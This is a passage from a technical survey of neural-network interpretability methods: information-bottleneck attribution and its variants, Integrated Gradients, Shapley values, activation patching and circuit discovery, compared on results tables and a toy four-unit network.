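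Sharma and colleagues report the same pattern in larger models. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B further on maths problems, TALE could not improve its score of 87.5% on a similar maths test, but raised its score on a different one from 36.7% to 44.1%. The line between familiar and unfamiliar is less clear here, because for a model with 120 billion parameters they describe the second test as familiar in the text but list it as unfamiliar in the results table. One gain in *TELL-TALE* does not fit the pattern. When TALE removed seven layers from a Llama 3.1 8B trained on Winogrande, a test of common sense, the model's score on that same test rose from 85.0% to 86.7%.

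To test whether the distances cause the loss of accuracy, Sharma and colleagues fitted a linear map that approximately reverses the effect of layer 23 and inserted it after the layer. Accuracy on a set of high-school maths questions rose from 36.0% to 37.5%, compared with 37.8% when they removed the layer. Random maps of a similar size reduced accuracy to about chance. However, reversing a layer has nearly the same effect as removing it, so almost any explanation of why removal helps would predict this result.

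Their measurements of layer 3 tell us more about what it means for a network to use one of its parts. They fitted one linear approximation of the layer to maths questions and another to questions about religion. The first typically lengthened activations by a factor of 1.22 and the second by a factor of 8.49, although the layer's weights were the same. An ablation result, like a mutual information score, can therefore change with the inputs used to measure it.

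## Attribution by information bottleneck

Noise can remove part of the information a unit carries, whereas switching the unit off removes all of it, so noise can be used to measure how much of an activation is needed for a decision. Information-bottleneck attribution (IBA) mixes noise into one layer of a trained network, without changing the weights, and looks for the most noise that still preserves the decision. The parts of the layer that must stay free of noise get high scores.

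The objective comes from the information bottleneck principle, which also lay behind the dispute over the information plane. Here it means choosing a variable Z to maximise

I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z),

where X is the input, Y is the label and β is the price of information. If β is zero, Z can be a full copy of X. As β rises, Z keeps only the information about X that helps most in predicting Y. By the data processing inequality, Z cannot carry more information about Y than about X, so once β exceeds 1 the best Z carries nothing.

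### Replacing activations with noise

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, apply this principle to trained image classifiers. Let R be the activations of one layer, with a value for each channel at each location in the image. They measure the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each of these values over many images. To explain one image, they replace R with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

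where ε is normally distributed noise with the same mean and standard deviation as R. The mask λ has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each activation. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise passes.

The mutual information between R and Z depends on the distribution of Z over all images, which is too complicated to calculate. Schulz and colleagues substitute a simple distribution Q, in which all the activations are independent and normal with means μ and standard deviations σ. The error this causes has a known sign. Write KL(P‖Q) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p/q) under P, which is never negative. Splitting p(z|r)/p(z) into p(z|r)/q(z) times q(z)/p(z) and averaging the logarithms gives

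I(R;Z) = E[KL(P(Z|R)‖Q(Z))] − KL(P(Z)‖Q(Z)).

The first term is therefore an upper bound on the mutual information. For one activation that lies t standard deviations from its mean, it comes to

−ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²t² − 1] nats.

This penalty is zero at λ = 0 and grows without limit as λ approaches 1, because an exact copy of a continuous activation would carry infinite information.

The version for a single image works as follows:

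1. Set every λ to 0.993, so that almost everything passes.
2. Run ten copies of the image through the network, each with different noise.
3. Adjust the mask to reduce the cross-entropy for the target class plus β times the total information cost.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten adjustments.
5. Add up the costs of all the channels at each location, convert them to bits and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

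Schulz and colleagues also blur the mask during optimisation, because later layers skip some locations and the mask would otherwise form a grid pattern. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces scored up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree scored close to zero.

The alternative is to train a second network on the whole training set to predict the mask from activations at several depths. Once trained, this network can produce the mask for a new image without any optimisation. Schulz and colleagues generally recommend the single-image version, which did better in their tests.

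### What a score of zero means

If a location scores exactly zero, λ is zero in every channel there, and the later layers receive only noise from it. If the network still gives the target class a high probability, it does not need the activations at that location. This argument does not require the upper bound.

However, the network may still use activations that it does not need. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that an image with several objects of the same class contains redundant evidence, some of which the mask may discard. If an image shows two dogs and either is enough for the answer "dog", a low score for one of them does not show that the network ignored it.

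The guarantee applies to activations, not pixels. Each activation in the middle of a convolutional network depends on many surrounding pixels, so a pixel under a location with a score of zero can still affect the decision through neighbouring locations.

Scores close to zero are harder to interpret because they can add up. With the β that Schulz and colleagues prefer, the information bound on ResNet-50 averaged 0.098 nats per activation. The layer has 28 × 28 locations and 512 channels, so the total is about 39,000 nats, or 57,000 bits. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes at most 10 bits. Part of the excess arises because the method treats activations as independent and so counts shared information many times. Schulz and colleagues argue that scores in bits can be compared across models and images, but such comparisons would be fair only if the bound were about equally loose in each case.

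The map also depends on which class the mask is fitted to. ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of the images correctly without a bottleneck and 98.4% with masks fitted to the correct labels, so the masks corrected at least 93% of the network's mistakes by suppressing evidence for other classes. For those images, the map shows what could support the right answer, but explaining why the network gave the wrong one would require a mask fitted to the class it chose.

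### The tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten other methods on ImageNet. In the degradation test, they replaced square tiles of an image with a constant value, starting with the highest-scoring tiles in one run and the lowest-scoring in another. A good attribution map should make the target probability fall quickly in the first run and slowly in the second, so the score is the area between the two probability curves. In the bounding-box test, if the box around the object contained n pixels, they took the n highest-scoring pixels in the image and measured the share inside the box.

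| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.420 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.510 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| IBA, single image | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| IBA, trained network | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.484 | 0.437 |

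These degradation scores are for tiles of 8 × 8 pixels. With larger tiles, Guided Grad-CAM narrowly beat IBA on ResNet-50, the only one of the six comparisons that IBA lost.

The degradation results favour IBA somewhat, because Schulz and colleagues tuned its settings for the best degradation score but ran the other methods with their authors' suggested settings. The margins in the bounding-box test are much larger, but that test measures whether a map highlights the object, rather than what the network uses. If a network recognised a locomotive by the train tracks, an example Schulz and colleagues give, a map that correctly highlighted the tracks would lose points.

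### The penalty, the noise and the layer

The user has to choose β, the noise and the layer, and each choice can change the map. In a layer with k activations, Schulz and colleagues got their best results with β around 10/k. At 100/k, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 42.7%, so the masks had often removed evidence that the network needed. At 1000/k and above, the map was uniform and the probability of the correct class was zero.

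The noise makes the scores depend on how far an activation is from its mean. At λ = ½, an activation at its mean scores 0.46 bits, while an activation two standard deviations away scores 1.18 bits. Two locations that need equal protection from noise can therefore get very different scores.

A deeper problem is that the network was not trained with such noise. The noise is independent at every location, whereas activations for real images are correlated across locations. The network may therefore fail on a noisy input because it is unlike the training data, even if the missing information was unimportant. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) raises this concern about the faithfulness of all bottlenecks added after training.

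The choice of layer can be just as important. In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied IBA to BERT and placed the bottleneck after layer 9. When they compared layers on film reviews, layers 1, 8 and 9 gave more meaningful scores than the others. Removing the 11% of words with the highest scores from the reviews reduced the probability of the target class by 0.229, compared with 0.090 for Integrated Gradients. On news articles, IBA reduced it slightly less than Integrated Gradients did, by 0.029 against 0.036.

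Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* that maps from different layers of image transformers differed more the further apart the layers were. In one photograph, a map from an early layer highlighted a person holding a racket, and maps from deeper layers increasingly focused on the racket. No single layer gave the best map for most images.

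### Moving to the input or to several layers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) show in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* that putting the bottleneck on the pixels, which would avoid having to choose a layer, makes the upper bound looser. The simple distribution Q is a reasonable approximation in deep layers, but in early ones it leads to an overestimate of the information, so the optimisation adds too much noise. When they moved the bottleneck towards the input of VGG-16, the broom in one image faded from the map.

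InputIBA uses a deep bottleneck to guide one on the input. It first fits an ordinary IBA mask in a deep layer. It then trains a generator to find noise on the pixels that produces the same distribution of activations in that layer. This pixel mask replaces Q as the reference for a final bottleneck on the input. The resulting maps have the full resolution of the image, and the method also works on recurrent networks. On one such network, ordinary IBA gave high scores to every word of a film review.

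InputIBA matched the objects' bounding boxes more closely than IBA, with a score of 0.476 against 0.356, but it took 24 seconds per image on VGG-16. When Zhang and colleagues removed the top-scoring pixels and retrained the network, Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps did slightly better than both IBA and InputIBA. Blurring InputIBA's maps closed the gap, which suggests that results on this test depend partly on how smooth the maps are.

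Hong and colleagues instead put bottlenecks in several layers at once. Their method, CoIBA, gives each image patch one value of λ for all the chosen layers, so a patch with λ = 0 is replaced by noise in every one of them. To avoid choosing a separate β for each layer, they penalize only the information that passes the first bottleneck, which they argue is at least the average over all the bottlenecks. The data processing inequality does not imply this, because a later bottleneck can also pass on information about the noise that an earlier one added.

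In their main test, Hong and colleagues deleted pixels in order of score and, in a separate run, inserted them into a blank image. CoIBA still did better than IBA and the other methods on all ten image transformers tested. On the standard ViT-B model, the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, was 13.01 for CoIBA and 17.23 for IBA. The area under the insertion curve, where higher is better, was 62.58 for CoIBA and 59.06 for IBA. CoIBA also did best on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial images for which the correct explanation is known.

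Using several layers reduces the arbitrariness but doesn't remove it, because Hong and colleagues still searched for the first layer, the last layer and β. They used layers 4 to 12 in smaller models and 8 to 24 in larger ones. The main paper gives β as 1, but the supplement gives it as 10.

### Captions, time series and circuits

Other methods keep the noise but change the target. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) explains CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into lists of numbers and compares them. The target for the image mask is the caption's list, and the target for the caption mask is the image's list. The optimisation keeps the two lists similar while reducing the information that gets through, so it does not need labels, but it assumes that the caption describes the image.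 For models with several kinds of input, *TIB* (2026) proposes a bottleneck that does not rely on such an assumption.

*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) uses a bottleneck to find the relevant parts of a signal, such as a heart recording, and then looks for a change to only those parts that would alter the prediction. This connects the two explanations, but if the bottleneck discards redundant evidence, the search cannot change that evidence.

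Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, use noise to find a circuit, meaning a small part of a language model that is enough for a particular task. They give each attention head, or each connection between components, its own λ. (An attention head is a unit of a transformer that moves information between words.) The mask is the same for all the examples of a task, and the loss is

KL(full model's output ‖ noisy model's output) + β × information cost.

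Because the target is the model's own output, the objective does not reward the mask for correcting the model's mistakes. After the optimisation, the method keeps the heads or connections with the highest λ, up to a chosen number.

Bian and colleagues tested this method on GPT-2 small with two tasks: completing a sentence with the correct one of two names, and giving the end year of a war that started in, for example, 1741. To test the circuit, they replaced everything outside it with activations from altered prompts. These replacements differ from the noise used to find the circuit, so good results are stronger evidence that the circuit matters.

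When selecting connections, IBCircuit did better on both tasks than ACDC, a method that removes connections one at a time. When selecting heads, it did well with small circuits on the names task, but ACDC's small circuits were better on the years task. Removing the information penalty from the loss made IBCircuit only slightly worse at recovering the heads that earlier researchers had identified for the names task, while removing the output comparison made it much worse. So most of its success on that task seems to come from matching the model's output.

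IBCircuit lets the user choose the size of the circuit. *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits*, presented at a computer-vision conference in 2026, uses a single threshold on each connection's contribution and a statistical test to limit the number of false selections. It aims for circuits that are necessary as well as sufficient, because a sufficient circuit could include components the model does not need.

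### Bottlenecks during training

Training the network with the noise avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information*, do this for tables of data with a method called the Distributed Information Bottleneck. Each input feature Xᵢ passes through its own noisy encoder, which turns it into a representation Uᵢ. A further network combines the representations to predict Y. Training reduces

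β Σ KL(P(Uᵢ|Xᵢ)‖N(0,1)) − E[ln q(Y|U)],

where N(0,1) is a standard normal distribution and q is the network's prediction. Training starts with β near zero and raises it until no information gets through, so a single run produces a whole series of models. Each one shows how much information comes from each feature at that price.

In one example, a model predicts how many bikes people will rent from 12 facts about the date, time and weather. With about two bits of information in total, the model distinguished commuting hours, the middle of the night and the rest of the day, and partly distinguished hot weather from cold. With four bits, it also used whether it was a working day, and predicted about as well as a neural network that receives every feature in full but cannot combine them.

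Features that work only in combination disappear early as β rises. To predict the XOR of A and B, the model needs two bits of input, one from each feature, to get one bit about the answer, so ideally it stops using them once β exceeds ½. If the answer were A alone, one bit of input would give one bit about the answer, and the model would ideally keep using A until β reached 1.

Murphy and Bassett warn that the results are easy to overinterpret, because they show which distinctions reach the model but not how its output would change if a feature changed. If two columns are interchangeable, such as the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, the penalty favours using only one. The trained model does depend on that column, but a second run could select the other.

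Murphy has since applied the idea inside image transformers, where patches of an image exchange information only through attention. He trained small models with a bottleneck after each of their 36 attention heads.

| β | Active heads |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 36 |

The only head that remained at β = 10 seemed to mark patches that resembled others in the same image. Murphy tested this by copying a patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places, and the head's message changed more as the number of copies increased. Models trained from three random starts all had such a head.

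This explanation is unusually clear, but it describes a network trained to communicate as little as possible. The model was 69.2% accurate without any attention, an ordinary one was 78.2% accurate, and the models with few active heads fell in between. An ordinary network may well spread the same work over many heads. Each value of β also required training a separate model for 1,000 epochs. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* (2025) likewise changes the training, then applies existing attribution methods to the resulting network.

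### Comparison with the next-layer criterion

IBA and MIPP both look for parts of a network that can go without losing something, but they differ in almost every other respect.

| | IBA, single image | MIPP |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | One image | A dataset |
| What must survive | The decision | The next layer's activations |
| Weights | Fixed | Retrained after each masking |
| What is measured | Upper bound on information, in bits | Difference in squared error |
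| Cost | 100 runs of the network per image | Up to 100 epochs of retraining per unit |

IBA is better suited to explaining the original network because it keeps the weights fixed. In the four-unit network, noise in h2 or h4 doesn't change the output, so their masks fall to zero. Noise in h1 or h3 does change it, so both get positive scores if β is small enough. IBA therefore never picks out h2 instead of h1, as MIPP can. It also gives h1 a positive score on the input A = 1, B = 0, where h1 got zero when the mutual information was split into scores for single inputs. But IBA cannot show that h2 could replace h1 after retraining.

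IBA can explain a single decision, which MIPP cannot. But its map for one image may not apply well to the next, and averaging many maps can hide a feature that matters only occasionally. Fitting a mask to a whole dataset, as IBCircuit does, is closer to MIPP's selection but keeps the weights fixed.

IBA also checks the output directly, whereas MIPP's threshold limits only the error in one layer. But IBA's mask depends on the chosen class, while MIPP preserves whatever information the surviving units in the next layer need, including information about other classes.

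Neither IBA nor MIPP measures the true mutual information. IBA's bound can be thousands of times too high, and MIPP's loss difference depends on the scale of the next layer. IBA avoids this dependence on scale because it measures each activation in standard deviations and adjusts the noise to match.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes IBA as needing one optimisation per attribution. For a single image, this takes far less computation than MIPP. Even for all 2,560 images that MIPP would use on CIFAR-10, IBA would need 256,000 runs of the network, each with a backward pass. MIPP's maximum for a layer of 512 units was about a million updates, each on a batch of 128 images. MIPP's updates involve only one layer, but fitting a mask to the same images would still take relatively little computation, and it would check which of MIPP's selected units the original network needs.

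## Gradient, Shapley and circuit methods compared

Like information-bottleneck attribution, most widely used explanation methods keep a network's weights fixed and measure how changes to its inputs or units affect its output. They differ in which changes they make and in how they divide credit among units that jointly affect the output.

### Integrated Gradients and conductance

A gradient measures how fast the output changes with one input, but only for very small changes. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x. Input j receives the score

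(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Suppose the inputs are the hidden units of the four-unit network, and the baseline is zero. h2 and h4 always score zero, because the output does not depend on them. When A is 1 and B is 0, h1 scores 1 and h3 scores 0. When A and B are both 1, the output rises along the first half of the line and falls back along the second, so h1 and h3 both score zero, even though switching off either one would change the output from 0 to 1. The scores also depend on the baseline. If it were ½ for every unit, h1 and h3 would each score −½ on the same input.

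Conductance extends the method to hidden units. It still moves the network's inputs along the line, but counts only the change in the output that passes through a given unit y:

Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dα.

Since h1 to h4 copy inputs, their scores stay the same. In the next layer, when A and B are both 1, u1 scores 2 and u2 scores −2. These two large effects cancel, and they don't appear in the layer below.

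In *Model-Specific Task Similarity for Vision-Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used conductance to predict which of 48 image-and-text models would do best on a new task. For five of the models, they checked whether tasks that drew on similar layers also had similar accuracy. The rank correlations were between 0.01 and 0.13, which was better than comparing descriptions of the tasks but still makes conductance a weak guide to performance.

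### Shapley values on a fixed or retrained network

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. One adds the players in every possible order, records how much each raises the payoff on joining, and averages the results. If v(S) is the payoff to a set S of the n players, player i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i.

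SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies this to a single prediction. The payoff is the network's average output when the units in S keep their actual values and the others take values from randomly chosen inputs. In the four-unit network, the average is ½ when all the values are random or when only h1 or only h3 is fixed. Fixing both moves it to 0 or 1. SHAP credits this change to whichever of the two is fixed second, so on average h1 and h3 get half each, and h2 and h4 get nothing.

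SAGE divides up a network's predictive power over a whole dataset. It comes from the 2020 paper by Covert and colleagues that is also the source of MIPP's predictor-loss estimate. SAGE's payoff is the fall in average loss when the network receives the values in S. If the missing values are independent random draws, h1 and h3 again get half each.

The shares change if one trains a new predictor for each set of units. A flexible predictor can work out the output from h3 and either copy of A. Leaving aside h4, which adds nothing, there are six possible orders:

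- h3 completes a working pair in the four orders where it does not come first, so its share is two-thirds.
- h1 completes one only in the order h3, h1, h2, so its share is one-sixth.
- h2 also gets one-sixth, from the order h3, h2, h1.

The fixed network gives the same shares without retraining if the random draws must be consistent with the known values, because h2 then determines h1. SAGE's formal definition uses such conditional draws, although in practice people usually draw the missing values independently, which is easier. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers in which the conditional version of SHAP gives large scores to irrelevant features. Conditional draws likewise give a large share to h2 here, although the network doesn't use it.

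A low share is also a poor reason to prune a unit. If the layer had ten copies of A instead of two, h3 would get 10/11 and each copy 1/110. A rule that deleted the lowest-scoring units first would delete every copy of A before h3.

### Activation patching and circuits

Researchers who study language models often look for circuits, usually by activation patching. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the network:

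1. Run it on a clean input and store the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted input that lacks the signal of interest.
3. Repeat one of these runs with a single component's activation swapped in from the other.

Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, and putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it.

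In the four-unit network, suppose the clean input has A = B = 1, which gives an output of 0, and the corrupted input has A = 0 and B = 1, which gives 1. Swapping h1 in either direction changes the output, but swapping h2 or h3 does not. Swapping h3 has no effect because B is the same in both inputs, so finding h3 requires a second pair in which B changes. The circuit a researcher finds therefore depends on what they chose to corrupt.

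ACDC (Conmy et al., 2023) automates the search by repeatedly removing the connections whose removal has the smallest effect, whereas IBCircuit learns a noise mask. Because ACDC does not retrain the network, it never keeps h2 as a substitute for h1. But if the next layer read min(1, h1 + h2), the order of removal would determine which copy ACDC kept, as it does with MIPP.

### Results on the four-unit network

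The Integrated Gradients scores in this table are averages over all inputs, and the patching results use pairs of inputs that differ in A, B or C.

| Method | Question it answers | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and conductance, zero baseline | How much of the output's change from the baseline passes through the unit? | ¼ | 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| Setting the unit to zero | On what share of inputs does the output become wrong? | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
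| SHAP and SAGE, independent draws | What share of the fixed network's result is due to the unit? | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Shapley values with retrained predictors | What share of the available predictive power does the unit add? | ⅙ | ⅙ | ⅔ | 0 |
| Activation patching | Does the unit carry a difference between two inputs to the output? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Next-layer selection (MIPP) | Do the other remaining units need this one to reproduce the next layer? | If tested after h2 | If tested after h1 | Yes | No |

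Only the retrained Shapley values and MIPP give h2 any credit, because both allow a new predictor to use it. They differ partly because they have different targets. If the payoff is mutual information with the next layer, the Shapley values are 0.83 bit for h3 and 0.33 bit each for h1 and h2. These add up to the 1.5 bits in u, but you can't tell from them that h3 and one copy would be enough.

### What a score implies about behaviour

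Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for methods that are complete and linear, which include Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a positive score does not guarantee that increasing a feature would raise the output, and a zero score does not guarantee that the network ignores it, though people often read scores this way. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

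A model with one input shows why. Let the actual input be 1 and the baseline 0. Completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). Now suppose that f(t) = t for values of t near 1, and change f only near 0:

- If f(0) = 0, the score is 1.
- If f(0) = 1, the score is 0.
- If f(0) = 3, the score is −2.

In all three cases, the output rises with the input around 1. A function that falls around 1 could also have any of these scores, so we cannot infer the direction from the score. If a model has more inputs but uses only one of them, linearity reduces it to the same case. The argument requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood of interest and a network that can represent such functions, as ReLU networks of moderate size can.

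Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that no test based only on these scores can guarantee better results than guessing. This conclusion concerns the worst case, and the tests might work better on trained networks, so they trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether changing the feature had much effect at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

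One could reply that these questions are unfair because Integrated Gradients divides up the difference between an output and a baseline. A user who wants to know about that difference should expect the score to depend on what happens far from the input. This defends the formula well, but it doesn't justify the common practice of reading a score near zero as "no effect".

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and querying the model directly to answer it. For example, suppose the output cannot change faster than the features do, and the question is whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs of the model would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For one feature, the same calculation gives five runs.

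The theorem does not cover MIPP or SAGE, because neither divides up the output for a single example, but this does not make them better guides to the effect of changing a feature. MIPP can fail at this task even when the network computes an ordinary function, because it can select a column the network never uses.

### Agreement between neuron scores

In larger networks there is no known correct answer, so researchers compare methods with each other or with the effects of ablation. In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) did both on two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. For a given neuron, they found the 50 image patches that activated it most. They then used Integrated Gradients to score the neurons in an earlier layer, switched some of those neurons off and counted how many of the 50 patches were no longer among the given neuron's top 50.

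For single neurons, the correlation between score and damage was above 0.6 in every layer tested. It fell as larger groups were switched off, as one would expect if neurons can compensate for each other's loss. Among the alternatives, a gradient-based version of SHAP did about as well, while Knockoff did poorly.

Cao and colleagues also compared the neurons their method selected with those selected by two other methods, NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT. Each method selected the same number of neurons, so each overlap score below is the share of neurons that two selections have in common.

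| Pair of methods | ResNet50 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| NeurFlow and NeuronMCT | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| NeurFlow and NeuCEPT | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT | 0.48 | 0.55 |

An overlap of about one-half may be weaker agreement than it appears. NeurFlow selects up to 16 neurons for every neuron it selected in the layer above, so it can select as many as 256 after two steps. In a layer of 512 neurons, two random selections of that size would also share about half their neurons on average.

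Even when methods agree that a neuron matters, it may respond to more than one concept. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) compared the 30% of GPT-2 neurons that responded most strongly to positive film reviews with the 30% that responded most strongly to negative ones. The two groups overlapped by more than 60%, twice what chance would give. In wider tests with three scoring methods, masking the neurons for one concept also harmed others, whichever method was used. Intervening only when a neuron's activation was in the range typical of the target concept reduced these side effects by up to 25 percentage points. Methods that keep or remove whole neurons, such as MIPP, cannot target specific activation ranges.

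### Different circuits for the same task

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether two different circuits imply two different mechanisms. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to continue a sequence by copying a token (a word or part of a word) from earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data.

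The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and had different connections. But connections found only with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with tokens of the same frequency also produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to backup routes, because small differences in the data can determine which connection ACDC keeps when several can do the same job.

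They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablation confirmed that the models used different components for the two tasks, and the tests detected this difference. For the copying task in Pythia, the tests could have missed advantages below about one to three percentage points, and the tests did not cover differences between positions in the prompt.

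An evaluation can hide missing connections in a circuit. Suppose a search on the four-unit network misses the connection from h1 to u2 but finds everything else. If the evaluation keeps only the selected connections, u2 is always 0, and the output is wrong when A and B are both 1. If it instead keeps every outgoing connection of the selected units, it restores the missing one and the circuit looks perfect. In the Pythia models, keeping these extra connections raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

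Agreement between circuits is therefore better measured by what they can do than by which connections they share. The same applies to two MIPP runs that differ only in which copy of A they keep.

### The closest comparison with next-layer selection

No published study appears to compare MIPP with Integrated Gradients, SHAP, SAGE or circuit discovery on the same network. Westphal and colleagues compare it only with other pruning methods, and Fan and colleagues compare their own method with pruning by weights. Westphal and colleagues cite the SAGE paper for the finding that central MNIST pixels matter most, but do not run SAGE on their own networks.

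*NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) comes closer, with almost the same objective as MIPP. Working back from the output, it aims to find a limited set of neurons in each layer with the most information about the neurons selected in the next. It does this for one class at a time. Since the exact problem is too hard, it replaces the next layer with the output neuron and uses knockoffs, the method that did poorly in NeurFlow's comparison. A knockoff is an artificial version of a neuron that has the same correlations with the other neurons but no link of its own to the output. NeuCEPT selects a neuron if that neuron predicts the output clearly better than its knockoff does.

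This substitution relies on each layer having a unique smallest set of neurons that makes the rest irrelevant. A layer with copies like h1 and h2 has no such unique set. A knockoff of h1 would also have to match h2 exactly, so h1 could never score higher than its knockoff. The same is true of h2, so the method would drop both. Grouping similar neurons first, as Vu and colleagues did with pixels, can avoid this.

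The NeuCEPT paper compares its method with Integrated Gradients and three other gradient-based methods on LeNet and VGG11. To create a mechanism they could look for, the researchers trained LeNet to recognise all ten digits, then trained it further to tell only odd from even. They expected the network to keep distinguishing individual digits internally. When they grouped images by the activations of the neurons NeuCEPT selected, the groups matched the original digits better than those from the other methods. In most of a further set of tests, protecting NeuCEPT's selected neurons from noise also preserved more accuracy. For input pixels, NeuCEPT did about as well as the other methods.

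Cao and colleagues got the opposite result on ResNet50. They used each method to select neurons for three image classes and masked the groups that seemed most relevant to a misclassified example. For bald eagles and great white sharks, masking NeuCEPT's neurons did not affect the prediction, while masking those selected with Integrated Gradients changed it substantially. For bees, masking either method's neurons affected the prediction.

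The two studies used different networks, and each favoured its authors' own method. Vu and colleagues looked for neurons that reveal differences between images of the same class, including neurons with low average activation, while Cao and colleagues looked for neurons whose removal changes the result. Neither study tested MIPP's retraining step.
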